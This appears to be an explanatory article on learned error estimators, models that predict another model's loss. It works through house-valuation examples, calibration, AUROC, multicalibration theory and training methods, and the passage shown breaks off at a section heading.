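# Learned error estimators for monitoring models: ranking errors and predicting their size

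## What is a learned error estimator?

A learned error estimator is a model trained to predict how wrong another model will be on a given input, before anyone knows the right answer. The idea is also called loss prediction. It belongs to uncertainty estimation, the part of machine learning that deals with how far to trust a model's output. Engineers use these estimators to choose which outputs a person should check, to send hard inputs to a stronger model, or to decide which new data to collect. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025), Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues credit Yoo and Kweon (2019) with the first explicit study of a loss-prediction module trained alongside the model whose loss it predicts.

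### A house-price model whose answers come late

House prices are a convenient first example because the true price usually becomes known, but only later. An automated valuation model takes the features of a home and returns a price. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* describes one in daily use. Zillow, an American property site, feeds location, floor area, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, tax records and past sales into its models. It publishes each value with a range around it and compares its values with real sale prices. Suppose a lender values a home in March and the home sells in August. The lender has to decide on the loan in March, but nobody can compute the valuation's error until August.

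The lender does have a record of past valuations and the sale prices that followed. A second model trained on that record can learn which kinds of homes the valuation model tends to get wrong, and can score each new valuation on the day it is made. AI Singapore's *Avoiding Costly Mistakes with Uncertainty Quantification for Algorithmic Home Valuations* (2025) shows why such a score adds useful information to the price. Two homes might both be valued at $500,000. The first stands among near-identical homes that sold for about that much in the past year. The second has no close match on record, and the valuation model has in effect averaged smaller homes at $400,000 and larger ones at $600,000. The valuation of the second home is more likely to be far off.

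The valuation model is the *primary model*, the one whose errors somebody wants to estimate. The *label* is the right answer for an input, here the sale price. The *error*, or *loss*, measures how far the primary model's output on one input is from the label. For example, a valuation of $500,000 for a home that sells at $460,000 has an absolute error of $40,000. The *error estimator* is the trained function that predicts this number without access to the label. It does not return a corrected price. AI Singapore's recipe uses only the size of the error and ignores its sign. The reason given is that the valuation model should already have learned any consistent tendency to overprice some kind of home.

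Some primary models output probabilities that can be used to estimate their own error without extra training. This *self-estimate* is the expected error implied by the model's own probabilities (the "self-entropy predictor" in Gollakota and colleagues). For example, suppose a model gives a 0.8 probability that a home will sell within 90 days, and its error is measured by squared loss. The loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the home sells and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. If 0.8 is the right probability, the loss will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For a probability p, the self-estimate is p(1 − p). A model that outputs only a valuation, such as $500,000, has no self-estimate because its output implies no probabilities.

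Where a self-estimate exists, it is the natural baseline for an error estimator. The estimator's *advantage* is how much lower its average squared error is than the self-estimate's when both predict the loss. The advantage can be zero or negative. *Uncertainty in automated valuation models* (Krause, Martin and Fix, 2020) compared error-based and model-based ranges around valuations for a large set of home sales. The model-based ranges did better except at the very highest confidence levels. A price range is not a predicted loss, so the result applies only loosely here, but it is a reason not to assume that an estimator based on past errors will always beat the self-estimate.

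### Size, order and flag

An error estimator usually returns one number per input. How good that number has to be depends on its use.

The most demanding use of an error estimate is to treat it as the predicted size of the error. Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from American lenders, reports a "forecast standard deviation" (FSD) with its valuations. An FSD of 10% means that about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the valuation, so between $450,000 and $550,000 for a home valued at $500,000. A lender can use the FSD to work out how much less than the valuation the home might sell for if the borrower defaults, and set aside money to cover the difference. If the real spread is 20%, the lender has set aside half of what it needs.

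Many decisions require only a ranking of errors. A lender with 1,000 new valuations and enough surveyors to visit fifty homes needs to know which fifty valuations are the worst, but not how large each error is. Suppose an estimator predicts errors of $10,000, $20,000 and $80,000 for three homes whose true errors are $30,000, $60,000 and $240,000. Each prediction is a third of the true error, but the ranking is correct. The method that Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) present in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* needs an estimator that gives higher values to cases with higher errors, but the estimator does not have to be accurate beyond that. Home buyers can use a ranking too. In *Harnessing uncertainty*, Pollestad and Oust (2025) simulated bidding with a model trained on more than 50,000 apartment sales in Oslo. Buyers who used uncertainty scores to filter out apartments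 with unreliable valuations had higher potential profit margins than buyers who relied on human evaluation.

The coarsest output is a yes-or-no *flag*, which marks an input whose estimated error is above a threshold. It can be used to decide when to refuse the automatic valuation and send a person instead. Property Finder, a property portal, says its system withholds an estimate when uncertainty exceeds acceptable bounds. With two thresholds instead of one, the flag becomes a grade. Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data Through the LPA Feedback Certificate* gives the cut-offs: high confidence for an FSD up to 13.0%, medium from 13.1% to 20.0%, and low from 20.1% to 40.0%. Grades are easier to use than standard deviations. When MISMO (2025), the American mortgage industry's standards body, launched a common confidence score for valuation models, it remarked that the FSD's complexity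 had held back its adoption. But grades lose detail, since a home with an FSD of 13.1% gets the same grade as one at 20.0% and a different grade from one at 13.0%.

If the predicted error sizes are reliable, we can sort them to rank the errors and apply a threshold to flag the large ones. We can't recover sizes from a ranking or from flags without more labels.

### Checking sizes and checking order

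*Calibration* is agreement between predicted figures and actual outcomes. If 100 homes each have a predicted 0.8 chance of selling within 90 days, about 80 should sell in that time. Among homes with a predicted miss of $20,000, the average miss should be about $20,000. Freddie Mac's 68% can be checked in the same way. Of 1,000 homes with an FSD of 10%, about 680 should sell within 10% of the valuation, and if only 500 do, the FSDs are too small. *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions* (Bastos and Paquette, 2025) reports this kind of check on price ranges for the San Francisco Bay Area. Ranges from one method, conformal quantile regression, had exact coverage, meaning that sale prices fell inside them at the stated rate.

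However, an estimator can be calibrated without ranking homes by error, simply by returning the overall average error for every home.

The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It requires a rule for what counts as an error, such as any valuation more than 10% off. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case. For example, suppose two bad valuations have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad valuation has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Multiplying all five scores by ten would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. It also doesn't depend on how far an error is beyond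 the cut-off, so a valuation 11% off counts as much as one 60% off.

### What the estimator has to work with

Two estimators trained on the same past errors can differ greatly if one receives more information about each case. Gollakota and colleagues classify estimators by the information they receive. Suppose a primary model gives 100 homes the same 0.8 chance of selling within 90 days, and half of the homes are in the old town and half on a new estate.

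| District | Homes | Sold within 90 days | Average squared loss | Self-estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old town | 50 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| New estate | 50 | 35 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A *prediction-only* estimator receives only the primary model's output. Here that output is 0.8 for all hundred homes, so the estimator has to return the same value for every home and can do no better than the self-estimate of 0.16. In other settings, the output alone carries information about the error. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) cites earlier work in which the absolute errors of valuation models tended to rise with the price of the home, so the valuation alone gives some indication of how large the error may be in dollars.

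An *input-aware* estimator also receives the features of the home, including the district. It can return 0.10 for the old town and 0.22 for the new estate, and so rank the riskier homes first. Using the district lowers the average squared error from the self-estimate's 0.0576 to 0.0540, a reduction of 0.06² = 0.0036. The reduction is small because almost all of the remaining error comes from chance in the individual sales, which no estimator could predict from the district.

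The table also shows that the primary model is calibrated overall but miscalibrated in each half. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every group that a given class of functions can pick out, and this model fails it when the class includes the district. The estimator's advantage came entirely from that failure, and Gollakota and colleagues prove that such an advantage comes from a failure of multicalibration in general.

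A *representation-aware* estimator also receives a representation of the input, usually a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. An internal representation comes from the primary model itself, typically from its last few layers. For example, Segment Anything, an image model that outlines objects, contains a small module that uses the model's internal representation to predict how well each outline overlaps with the true shape. An external representation comes from outside the primary model, and may be the output of another network, such as the image-and-text model CLIP, or a human's notes. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has its own doctors' observations and the patients' histories.

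The source of a representation determines whether it can give the estimator new information. The primary model computes its internal representation from the input, so a powerful enough estimator could recompute it from the same input. Providing it mostly reduces the computation a small estimator has to do. An outside source can add information that the input lacks. For example, a valuation model's data may not include a surveyor's note about damp in the cellar, and the estimator couldn't compute the note from that data.

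### When the incoming data change

*Distribution shift* means that the data a model receives in use differ statistically from its training data. Suppose a home valuation model has an average error of $20,000 for flats and $60,000 for houses. With nine flats to every house, its overall average error is $24,000. If the mix changes to half flats and half houses, the average rises to $40,000, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of home as before. If only flats come in, the data have also shifted, but the average falls to $20,000. Amoukou and colleagues call a shift *harmful* when it raises the primary model's error.

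Both of these are covariate shifts, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. An estimator that has learned the difference between flats and houses will give higher scores on average after the move to half and half, before any new sale prices arrive, which is why people use such scores to monitor deployed models. Another kind of shift changes the relation between inputs and labels but not the inputs. If interest rates jump and every home sells for 10% less than it would have in spring, the homes' features stay the same, and so do the estimator's scores, even if the model's errors have changed.

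### Why errors on the training data mislead

An error estimator learns from the primary model's past errors. The easiest errors to collect are those on the homes used to train the primary model, but they are usually the wrong ones to use. Suppose a valuation model returns the price of the most similar sale on record. For each of the 1,000 homes already on record, the most similar sale is the home's own, so the error is $0. An estimator trained on these errors will predict $0 for every home, even though the valuation model might be off by $30,000 on new ones.

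Most models memorise less than that, but flexible ones still memorise some. AI Singapore gives the example of newlyweds who love a home's kitchen and bid far above the market price. A flexible model can memorise that price, which makes its recorded error on the home small, and then overvalue the flat next door.

Training error can, as an exception, be a good estimate of error on new data. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) restates the classical result that this holds when the class of possible error regions has low complexity. An error region is the set of cases that the trained model gets wrong. Low complexity means, roughly, that the training procedure can produce only a limited variety of such sets, so it cannot adapt to individual cases. A model that stores one average price per district, with thousands of sales in each, would meet this condition.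 Even then, the result concerns the average error over all cases, whereas an error estimator has to distinguish between cases.

The same work discusses how to estimate the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet on record. The training sample's frequencies can't be used directly, because the share of such cases in it is zero by definition. The Good–Turing estimator instead counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 sales are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next sale is of a new kind is about 3%. This amounts to removing each sale in turn and checking whether its kind still occurs among the rest.

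Error estimation also relies on errors from data the primary model was not trained on. AI Singapore's method splits the past sales into, for example, five parts and values each part with a model trained on the other four, so every recorded error is for a home that the model had not been trained on. Amoukou and colleagues instead separate the data from the start. In their tests on California house prices and three other datasets, they drew the primary model's training data from 60% of the data and trained the error estimator on half of a separate 20%.

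## Can errors be easier to predict than the right answers?

Amoukou and colleagues argue that predicting a model's errors is often easier than the original task, for reasons to do with subgroups and the direction of errors. They grant that it might seem hard. An error estimator often has the same features as the primary model and far fewer labelled cases. If the primary model could not predict a home's price from its features, it isn't obvious that a second model could use the same features to predict how wrong the predicted price is.

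### A weak subgroup

A model can do well overall and still do badly on one recognisable kind of case. Suppose a model's past valuations cover 950 ordinary houses, with an average error of $15,000, and 50 thatched cottages, with an average error of $90,000. Fifty sales are too few for the model to learn how the state of the thatch, the size of the plot and the cost of insurance affect a cottage's price. But an estimator can learn from the errors on those sales that a cottage's valuation is likely to be poor, because the only feature it needs is the thatched roof.

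Amoukou and colleagues cite 2019 work by Sagawa and colleagues that found weak subgroups in natural data. They also give the example of an image classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The classifier does poorly on men with blond hair because it has learned patterns that hold for most of the photographs but not for these men. An estimator can predict many of the classifier's errors by recognising blond men, without being any better at the classifier's own task.

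Their tests on house prices and three other datasets are weaker evidence on this point, because the researchers created the weak subgroups. For a numerical feature, they removed 80% of the training cases on one side of the median. For a categorical feature, they removed one whole category. These tests can show what an estimator does when a weak subgroup exists, but not how often one arises naturally.

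One objection is that if a second model can find the cottages, somebody could use that finding to improve the first model. If every cottage sells for about $90,000 more than its valuation, the best response is to add $90,000 to cottage valuations. The subgroup argument gives a lasting reason to have an error estimator only if the cottage errors go in both directions or nobody will correct the valuation model.

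### Size without direction

Amoukou and colleagues write that the size of an error is often easier to predict than its direction, and credit the point to Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*. Zrnic and Candès train a model to predict the absolute error |f(X) − Y|, where f(X) is the primary model's prediction and Y is the label, and they note that they aim to predict only the error's magnitude. But they present magnitude as the quantity they need and don't say it is easier to predict than direction.

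Still, the claim is true in a simple constructed example. Suppose that homes sell for $4,000 per square metre, plus or minus an amount that depends on the district. On a new estate, every home sells for exactly $10,000 more or less than this rate implies, with equal probability. In the old town, the difference is $80,000. The best valuation of a 100-square-metre home is $400,000 in both districts. Nobody can predict from the features whether the home will sell above or below that valuation, but an estimator given the district can predict the size of every error exactly.

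Real prices scatter more smoothly, so even the best possible estimator mispredicts the size of many individual errors. If the scatter follows a normal curve, with a standard deviation of $10,000 on the estate and $80,000 in the old town, the average absolute errors are about $8,000 and $64,000. With half the homes in each district, an estimator that returns these two averages accounts for only about 40% of the variance in the absolute errors. The rest is chance, so a low score on this measure doesn't by itself mean that the estimator has missed something predictable.

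For squared error, there is an exact way to separate what somebody could fix from what they could not. Among homes with the same features,

expected squared error = variance of the prices + (average price − valuation)²

The variance is the scatter of prices among homes that look identical to the model. The other term comes from the model's consistent miss. Suppose the thatched cottages' prices have a standard deviation of $80,000, and the model undervalues them by $60,000 on average. The expected squared error is then 80,000² + 60,000² = 100,000², so a typical error is $100,000. Correcting the consistent miss would reduce it to $80,000, the lowest that any model using the same features could reach.

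Gollakota and colleagues similarly divide uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, from randomness in nature, and an *epistemic* part, from shortcomings in the model or its training data. An estimator trained on absolute or squared errors returns one figure that mixes the two. A predicted error of $100,000 for a cottage could come from erratic market prices or from a valuation model that somebody could easily improve.

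Zrnic and Candès give some evidence that the size of errors is predictable enough to be useful. They trained one model to predict the incomes of Californians in census data and another to predict the first model's absolute errors. Using the predicted errors to choose whose incomes to collect cut the number of labels needed by over 60% compared with choosing people at random. Their rule also gave more weight to people whose data had more influence on the final statistic, so the reduction wasn't due to the error model alone.

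### When knowing the error gives the answer

The coin-toss example depends on the label being a number, which can be too high or too low. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in only one way, so knowing that it is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer.

For example, a model that predicts whether homes will sell within 90 days might be right about 850 homes out of 1,000. Suppose an estimator picks out 100 of these homes, and the model is right about only 30 of them. If we reverse the model's answers for these 100 homes, 70 answers become right and 30 become wrong. The total rises from 850 to 890, so the model and the estimator together make a better classifier than the model alone.

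If the primary model already gives the best yes-or-no answer that the features allow, an estimator using the same features cannot find a group of cases where the model is wrong more than half the time, except by luck in a small sample. On average, then, at least half of the answers that such an estimator flags as wrong will be right.

Errors can still be predictable below that limit. The model might be wrong about 2% of homes on the new estate and 45% of those in the old town. A lender with a few surveyors would want to know this, even though flipping the old-town answers would make more of them wrong.

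The flipping argument also assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad. A hospital might want a screening model to answer yes whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. Most of its yes answers will be wrong, and an estimator could easily learn this, but flipping them would miss the patients the hospital wants to find.

The limit is much looser when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model sorts homes into ten price bands and puts 80% of thatched cottages in the wrong band. Its choice is right 20% of the time, which is still better than any of the other nine bands, each right about 9% of the time if they are equally likely. In general, the best guess among K answers can be wrong up to (K − 1)/K of the time, which is 50% for two answers, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. An estimator can therefore predict with near certainty that an answer is wrong without being able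 to identify a better one.

### A probability implies its own error

The flipping argument applies only above 50%. For a model that outputs probabilities, Gollakota and colleagues prove a stricter result, which covers any systematic difference between the loss and the self-estimate. They consider a label y that is 1 or 0, such as whether something "sold within 90 days", and a model that outputs a probability p that y is 1.

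Their main results are for *proper* losses. A loss is proper if a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. Squared loss, (y − p)², is proper. Absolute loss, |y − p|, is not. If the true chance of a sale is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected absolute loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30, so the loss rewards exaggeration. (They reduce the case of other losses to the proper one in an appendix.)

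Write H(p) for the self-estimate, which for squared loss is p(1 − p). For cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, it is the Shannon entropy of p. For every proper loss,

loss = H(p) + (y − p) × H′(p)

where H′(p) is the slope of H at p. With squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.8, for example, H(p) is 0.16 and H′(p) is −0.6. If the home sells, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.04, and if it does not, 0.16 + (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.64. Both match the squared losses computed directly.

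The identity holds because the loss at a fixed p has only two possible values, one for y = 0 and one for y = 1, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The line's slope is the loss at y = 1 minus the loss at y = 0, and its height at y = p is the self-estimate. We need properness only to show that the slope equals H′(p).

The loss differs from the self-estimate by (y − p) × H′(p). The model's output already determines H′(p), so to predict the loss better than the self-estimate does, an estimator has to predict something about y − p, which is the error in the probability itself. If y − p is positive on average for some recognisable group, then p is too low for that group and can be raised.

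### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares an estimator's advantage with the primary model's *multicalibration error*. This error is defined over a class of weight functions c, each of which gives every input x a weight c(x). For each function, we average c(x) × (y − p(x)) over all inputs and take the absolute value. The multicalibration error is the largest of these values. For example, if c is 1 for flats and 0 for everything else, the average is far from zero when the model's probabilities for flats are too high or too low overall.

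Let F be a class of error estimators, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let all losses and estimates lie between 0 and 1. Each estimator f in F gives one weight function, c = (f − H(p)) × H′(p). The weight is large where the estimator disagrees strongly with the self-estimate and where the label makes a large difference to the loss. With these weights, Gollakota and colleagues prove that

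½ × best advantage in F ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage in F′)

The class F′ is slightly larger than F because it also contains estimators that go only part of the way from the self-estimate to some f, or the same distance in the opposite direction.

To prove the left-hand inequality, let d = f − H(p) be the estimator's value minus the self-estimate, and let e be the actual loss minus the self-estimate. The self-estimate's squared error is e², and the estimator's is (e − d)² = e² − 2de + d². The advantage is the average of the first minus the second, which is 2de − d². Since d² is never negative, the advantage is at most twice the average of de. By the identity, e = (y − p) × H′(p), so de = c × (y − p), and the advantage is at most twice the multicalibration error. An estimator with a large advantage therefore identifies inputs where the model's probabilities are wrong.

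The proof of the right-hand inequality uses a flaw in the probabilities to build an estimator. Suppose that for some weight function the average of c × (y − p) is α > 0. Then the average of de is also α. Moving all the way from the self-estimate to f might overshoot, so the proof uses the estimator H(p) + αd, which moves only a fraction α of the way. Its advantage is 2α² − α² × (the average of d²). Since d lies between −1 and 1, the average of d² is at most 1, so the advantage is at least α². (If the average is −α, the estimator moves the other way.) So a multicalibration error of α guarantees that some estimator in F′ has an advantage of at least α².

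The guarantee is weak when the multicalibration error is small. An error of 0.01 ensures an advantage of only 0.0001, which would be hard to detect with a modest number of test cases. Gollakota and colleagues say the result shows that useful loss prediction is no easier than auditing the model for multicalibration, and not much harder. Their experiments are consistent with this, since the advantage rose with the multicalibration error.

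The theorem also depends on the class of estimators. A simple estimator gains no advantage from a primary model's flaws, even serious ones, if finding them takes more complicated functions than the estimator can represent.

### One fact, two uses

Suppose a model gives every home a 0.7 chance of selling within 90 days. Half the homes are flats, and 90% of them sell in time. The other half are houses, and 50% of them do. Overall, 70% of the homes sell, so the model is calibrated. This is not much of an achievement, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that anyone can get calibration trivially by always predicting the average label. With squared loss, the numbers are:

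| | Flats | Houses | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share sold | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Self-estimate at p = 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| True expected loss at p = 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Expected loss with corrected probabilities | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The third row follows from the identity. At p = 0.7 the slope H′(p) is −0.4. Flats sell at a rate 0.2 higher than the model predicts, so their expected loss is 0.21 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.13. Houses sell at a rate 0.2 lower than it predicts, so their expected loss is 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.29.

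An estimator that can tell flats from houses should return 0.13 for flats and 0.29 for houses. Each differs from the self-estimate by 0.08, so the advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064. The average squared error in predicting the loss falls from 0.0336 to 0.0272. If this is the only estimator in the class F, the multicalibration error is also 0.0064, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.0032 and 0.08.

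But we can use the same knowledge of flats and houses to correct the primary model instead. If the model outputs 0.9 for flats and 0.5 for houses, its expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The drop of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 by which each probability was off. Multiplying this drop by 0.16, the square of the slope, gives the advantage, 0.0064. The loss and the advantage are on different scales, so we can't compare the sizes of the two gains directly. Both gains come from the same knowledge about the homes, but only the correction makes the model better.

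After the correction, the estimator no longer has an advantage, because the model's self-estimates of 0.09 for flats and 0.25 for houses equal the true expected losses. The errors are still predictable, since a house has almost three times the expected loss of a flat, but the model's own probabilities are now enough to predict them. An advantage of zero can therefore mean that the model's probabilities already contain everything the estimator could find, which is a good reason to trust the self-estimate.

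The example changes if we count only whether a yes-or-no answer is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to this right-or-wrong loss. At p = 0.7, the model answers yes and estimates a 30% chance of being wrong. The true error rates are 10% for flats and 50% for houses, so its estimate is off by 0.2 for both, and the estimator's advantage is 0.2² = 0.04. Correcting the probabilities doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, because yes is still the best answer for flats and as good as no for houses. An estimator can therefore have an advantage even when nobody can improve the answers, as long as the probabilities behind them are wrong.

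*Selective classifiers* decline to answer when an error seems likely. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the performance gap between such a classifier and one that ranks its cases perfectly depends closely on how well the model can predict its own errors.

### The blind spot at 0.5

Loss prediction can't find one kind of flaw. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the home sells or not. A model that gives every home a probability of 0.5 therefore has a perfect self-estimate, which no estimator can improve on, even if 90% of flats and 10% of houses sell. Yet predicting 0.9 for flats and 0.1 for houses would reduce the model's average loss from 0.25 to 0.09.

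Gollakota and colleagues call such a point a blind spot. In the identity, it is where H′(p) is zero, so y − p drops out of the loss. Flaws near the blind spot still give a loss predictor an advantage, but only a small one. For example, suppose the model outputs 0.55 for every home, and the true rates are 0.75 for flats and 0.35 for houses. As in the earlier example, the probabilities are off by 0.2, and correcting them would cut the model's loss by 0.04. But the slope H′(p) is only −0.1, so the best advantage is 0.0004, one sixteenth of what it was at 0.7.

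A zero advantage under one loss therefore does not prove that the model is multicalibrated. A strictly proper loss, under which reporting anything other than the true probability does worse, has a single blind spot. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several losses whose blind spots differ.

Adding a fixed penalty of 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the home sells gives a second loss of this kind. The penalty doesn't depend on p, so the loss is still proper, but the blind spot moves from 0.5 to 0.7. For the model that always outputs 0.5, the loss is now 0.65 if the home sells and 0.25 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0.61 for flats and 0.29 for houses, while the model's self-estimate is 0.45 for both. An estimator that can tell flats from houses therefore has an advantage of 0.16² = 0.0256.

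### Models that output no probabilities

The arguments for error estimation and the theorem against it are largely about different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. The theorem compares an estimator with the probabilities that a model outputs, but a model that outputs only a valuation, such as $400,000, provides no probabilities to compare.

In the coin-toss example, $400,000 is the best valuation for the old-town home, but an estimator can still add that it will be $80,000 off. If the model instead returned the whole distribution, with equal chances of $320,000 and $480,000, anyone could compute the expected error of $80,000 from the output, and the estimator would add nothing. So when a model returns single numbers, an error estimator can supply information about the spread of outcomes that a fuller output would have included.

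Gollakota and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its predicted loss. In ordinary classification, once such a network is fully trained, either the predicted loss is hardly better than the self-estimate or the predictions can still be improved. They add that the second output may still help during training by revealing regions where the predictions are miscalibrated. In tasks such as outlining objects in an image, the prediction need not come with a self-estimate, so a predicted loss can be useful by itself.

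Zrnic and Candès also follow this division. When the label is a number, they train a separate model of the errors. When the label is yes or no, they instead use the classifier's own probability p to compute an uncertainty score, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Amoukou and colleagues also accept that, for a well-calibrated binary classifier, one could simply watch for predictions near 0.5.

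When a classifier's probabilities are poor, a trained estimator can have an advantage, and the theorem implies that the information it uses could also improve those probabilities. Even a customer who buys access to a model and can't retrain it can correct its probabilities. For example, a customer who finds that flats sell 90% of the time when the model outputs 0.7 can replace 0.7 with 0.9.

An estimator with outside information can beat a model even when the model has made the best possible use of its own inputs. Suppose the hospital's X-ray model, which was trained elsewhere, gives a probability of 0.7 to a set of patients whose images look alike, and 70% of them have the condition. Given the images alone, 0.7 is the right answer, and no audit using only the images would find a fault in it. But the hospital's notes might divide these patients into two equal groups, with rates of 90% and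 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for the flats and houses, and an estimator that uses the notes has an advantage of 0.0064.

Gollakota and colleagues point out that both a better predictor and a useful loss predictor are possible in such settings. The same is true of point predictions. Damp lowers prices, so the surveyor's note about the cellar would indicate the direction of a valuation's error as well as its likely size.

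## How is an error estimator trained?

An error estimator learns from a fitted primary model's losses on labelled cases that were not in the primary model's training data. Published methods differ mainly in what the estimator learns to predict and where its inputs come from.

### Dividing the data

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 home sales and splits them in the proportions that Amoukou and colleagues used. It fits the valuation model on 6,000 sales and sets 2,000 aside for a final test. It then values the other 2,000 homes with the fitted model and records the errors. The lender trains the estimator on half of those errors and uses the other half only to choose thresholds. In the original tests, both models were random forests, which average many decision trees, so the procedure doesn't require a neural network.

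The thresholds need to be chosen on separate data because a flexible estimator partly memorises the errors it learns from. Its high scores will coincide with large errors more often on those 1,000 homes than on new ones, so any threshold chosen using those 1,000 homes will look better than it is.

Setting aside this much data is difficult when labels are scarce. *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways around this. The first is similar to AI Singapore's five-part split, but repeats it with new random divisions of the data until there are enough held-out losses. The second suits data that arrive one case at a time. Each home sale, for example, is used first to measure the current valuation model's error and then to train the next model.

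However, the recorded errors then come from a series of different models. A large error from January may be a poor guide to the June model's error, because the model has since learned from that sale. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the estimator extra inputs that describe the state of the primary model. One measures how dense the training data are near the case, and another measures how much the model's possible predictions vary there. In their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), the features of the case alone were not enough.

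### Predicting the loss itself

DEUP's estimator learns by squared-error regression. If e(x) is the estimate for input x and L is the recorded loss, training minimises the average of

(e(x) − L)²

Under squared error, the best estimate for cases with the same features is their mean loss, just as the best valuation is the average price. If the valuations of three homes with the same features were off by $10,000, $10,000 and $100,000, the best estimate of the error would be $40,000. None of the three valuations was off by that amount, and most of it comes from the one large error.

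DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the noise, a(x), from the expected loss to leave the part that a better model could remove. For the thatched cottages, that part is the square of the model's consistent error. Biologists can estimate a(x) by repeating an assay on the same sample and measuring the variance of the results, but a lender can't get repeated sale prices for the same cottage under the same conditions. When repeated measurements aren't available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero. They regard the result as good enough for ranking if there is no reason to think the noise varies much between inputs. House prices probably don't meet that condition. An old town with erratic prices would come first in the ranking even if no model could value its homes any better. That ranking is fine for a lender who wants to avoid bad valuations, but it would mislead one deciding where to collect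 more data.

### Predicting right or wrong

A second target is whether the primary model's answer is wrong, with y = 1 for wrong and y = 0 for right. The estimator outputs a number q between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−w × y × log q − (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

When the weight w is 1, the best q is the share of such cases that the primary model gets wrong. For valuations, this target needs a cut-off for what counts as wrong, as AUROC does.

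A larger w increases the penalty for missed errors, which helps when errors are rare. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) recomputes w for each batch of training cases as log(1 + number right / number wrong). With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, w is log 10, or about 2.3. Under that weight, the best q for a group with a 10% error rate is 0.23/(0.23 + 0.9), or about 0.20. So we can't read q as the chance of an error, but we can still use it to rank cases, because for a fixed w the best q rises with the true error rate.

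### Predicting the order

The third target does not include the size of the error. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) planned to pay people to label the unlabelled images with the highest predicted losses. They attached a small loss-prediction module to an image network and trained the two together.

The first attempt trained the module to predict the network's loss using squared error. The network's loss falls throughout training, perhaps from an average of 2.3 at the start to 0.1 at the end, so a module can greatly reduce its squared error by tracking the average, without learning which images are harder than others. Active learning with this version did worse than earlier methods that had no such module.

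Their replacement compares two cases at a time. Let a and b be the module's predictions for the two cases, and let s be +1 if the first case has the higher actual loss and −1 otherwise. The margin loss is

max(0, 1 − s × (a − b))

The 1 is the margin, which Yoo and Kweon fixed in advance. Suppose two images have actual losses of 0.9 and 0.2, and the module predicts 0.5 and 0.3. The order is right, but the margin loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 because the gap between the predictions is smaller than 1. Predictions of 1.8 and 0.3 would reduce the margin loss to zero. If the module predicted 0.3 for the first image and 0.5 for the second, the order would be wrong and the margin loss would be 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

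Adding 100 to both predictions or dividing both actual losses by ten changes none of these figures. This solves the problem of the falling scale, but it also means the outputs are not predicted losses in any usable unit.

The falling scale is only a problem if the primary model is still learning. Once its weights are fixed, so are its losses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rank for Active Learning*, gave a reason to train on order that applies to a finished model too, which is that an estimator can have the lower squared error and still choose the wrong cases. For example:

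| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual loss | 0.50 | 0.70 | |
| Estimator X | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.0144 |
| Estimator Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1600 |

Someone with the budget to label one image should label image 2, which only estimator Y ranks first.

Li and colleagues also thought that pairs waste information. From a batch of 128 images, the margin loss uses 64 pairs out of a possible 8,128. Their listwise version ranks the whole batch and minimises D, the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ranks. For n cases, this amounts to maximising Spearman's rank correlation,

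1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

If four images have actual ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and predicted ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, then D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

Neural networks are trained using the effect of small changes in their outputs, though, and small changes in scores rarely affect ranks. Moving one score from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves every rank the same, so the ranks don't indicate whether that score should go up or down. Li and colleagues got around this by using a second network, trained beforehand on random lists of numbers, to convert scores into approximate ranks that vary smoothly.

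### When the targets disagree

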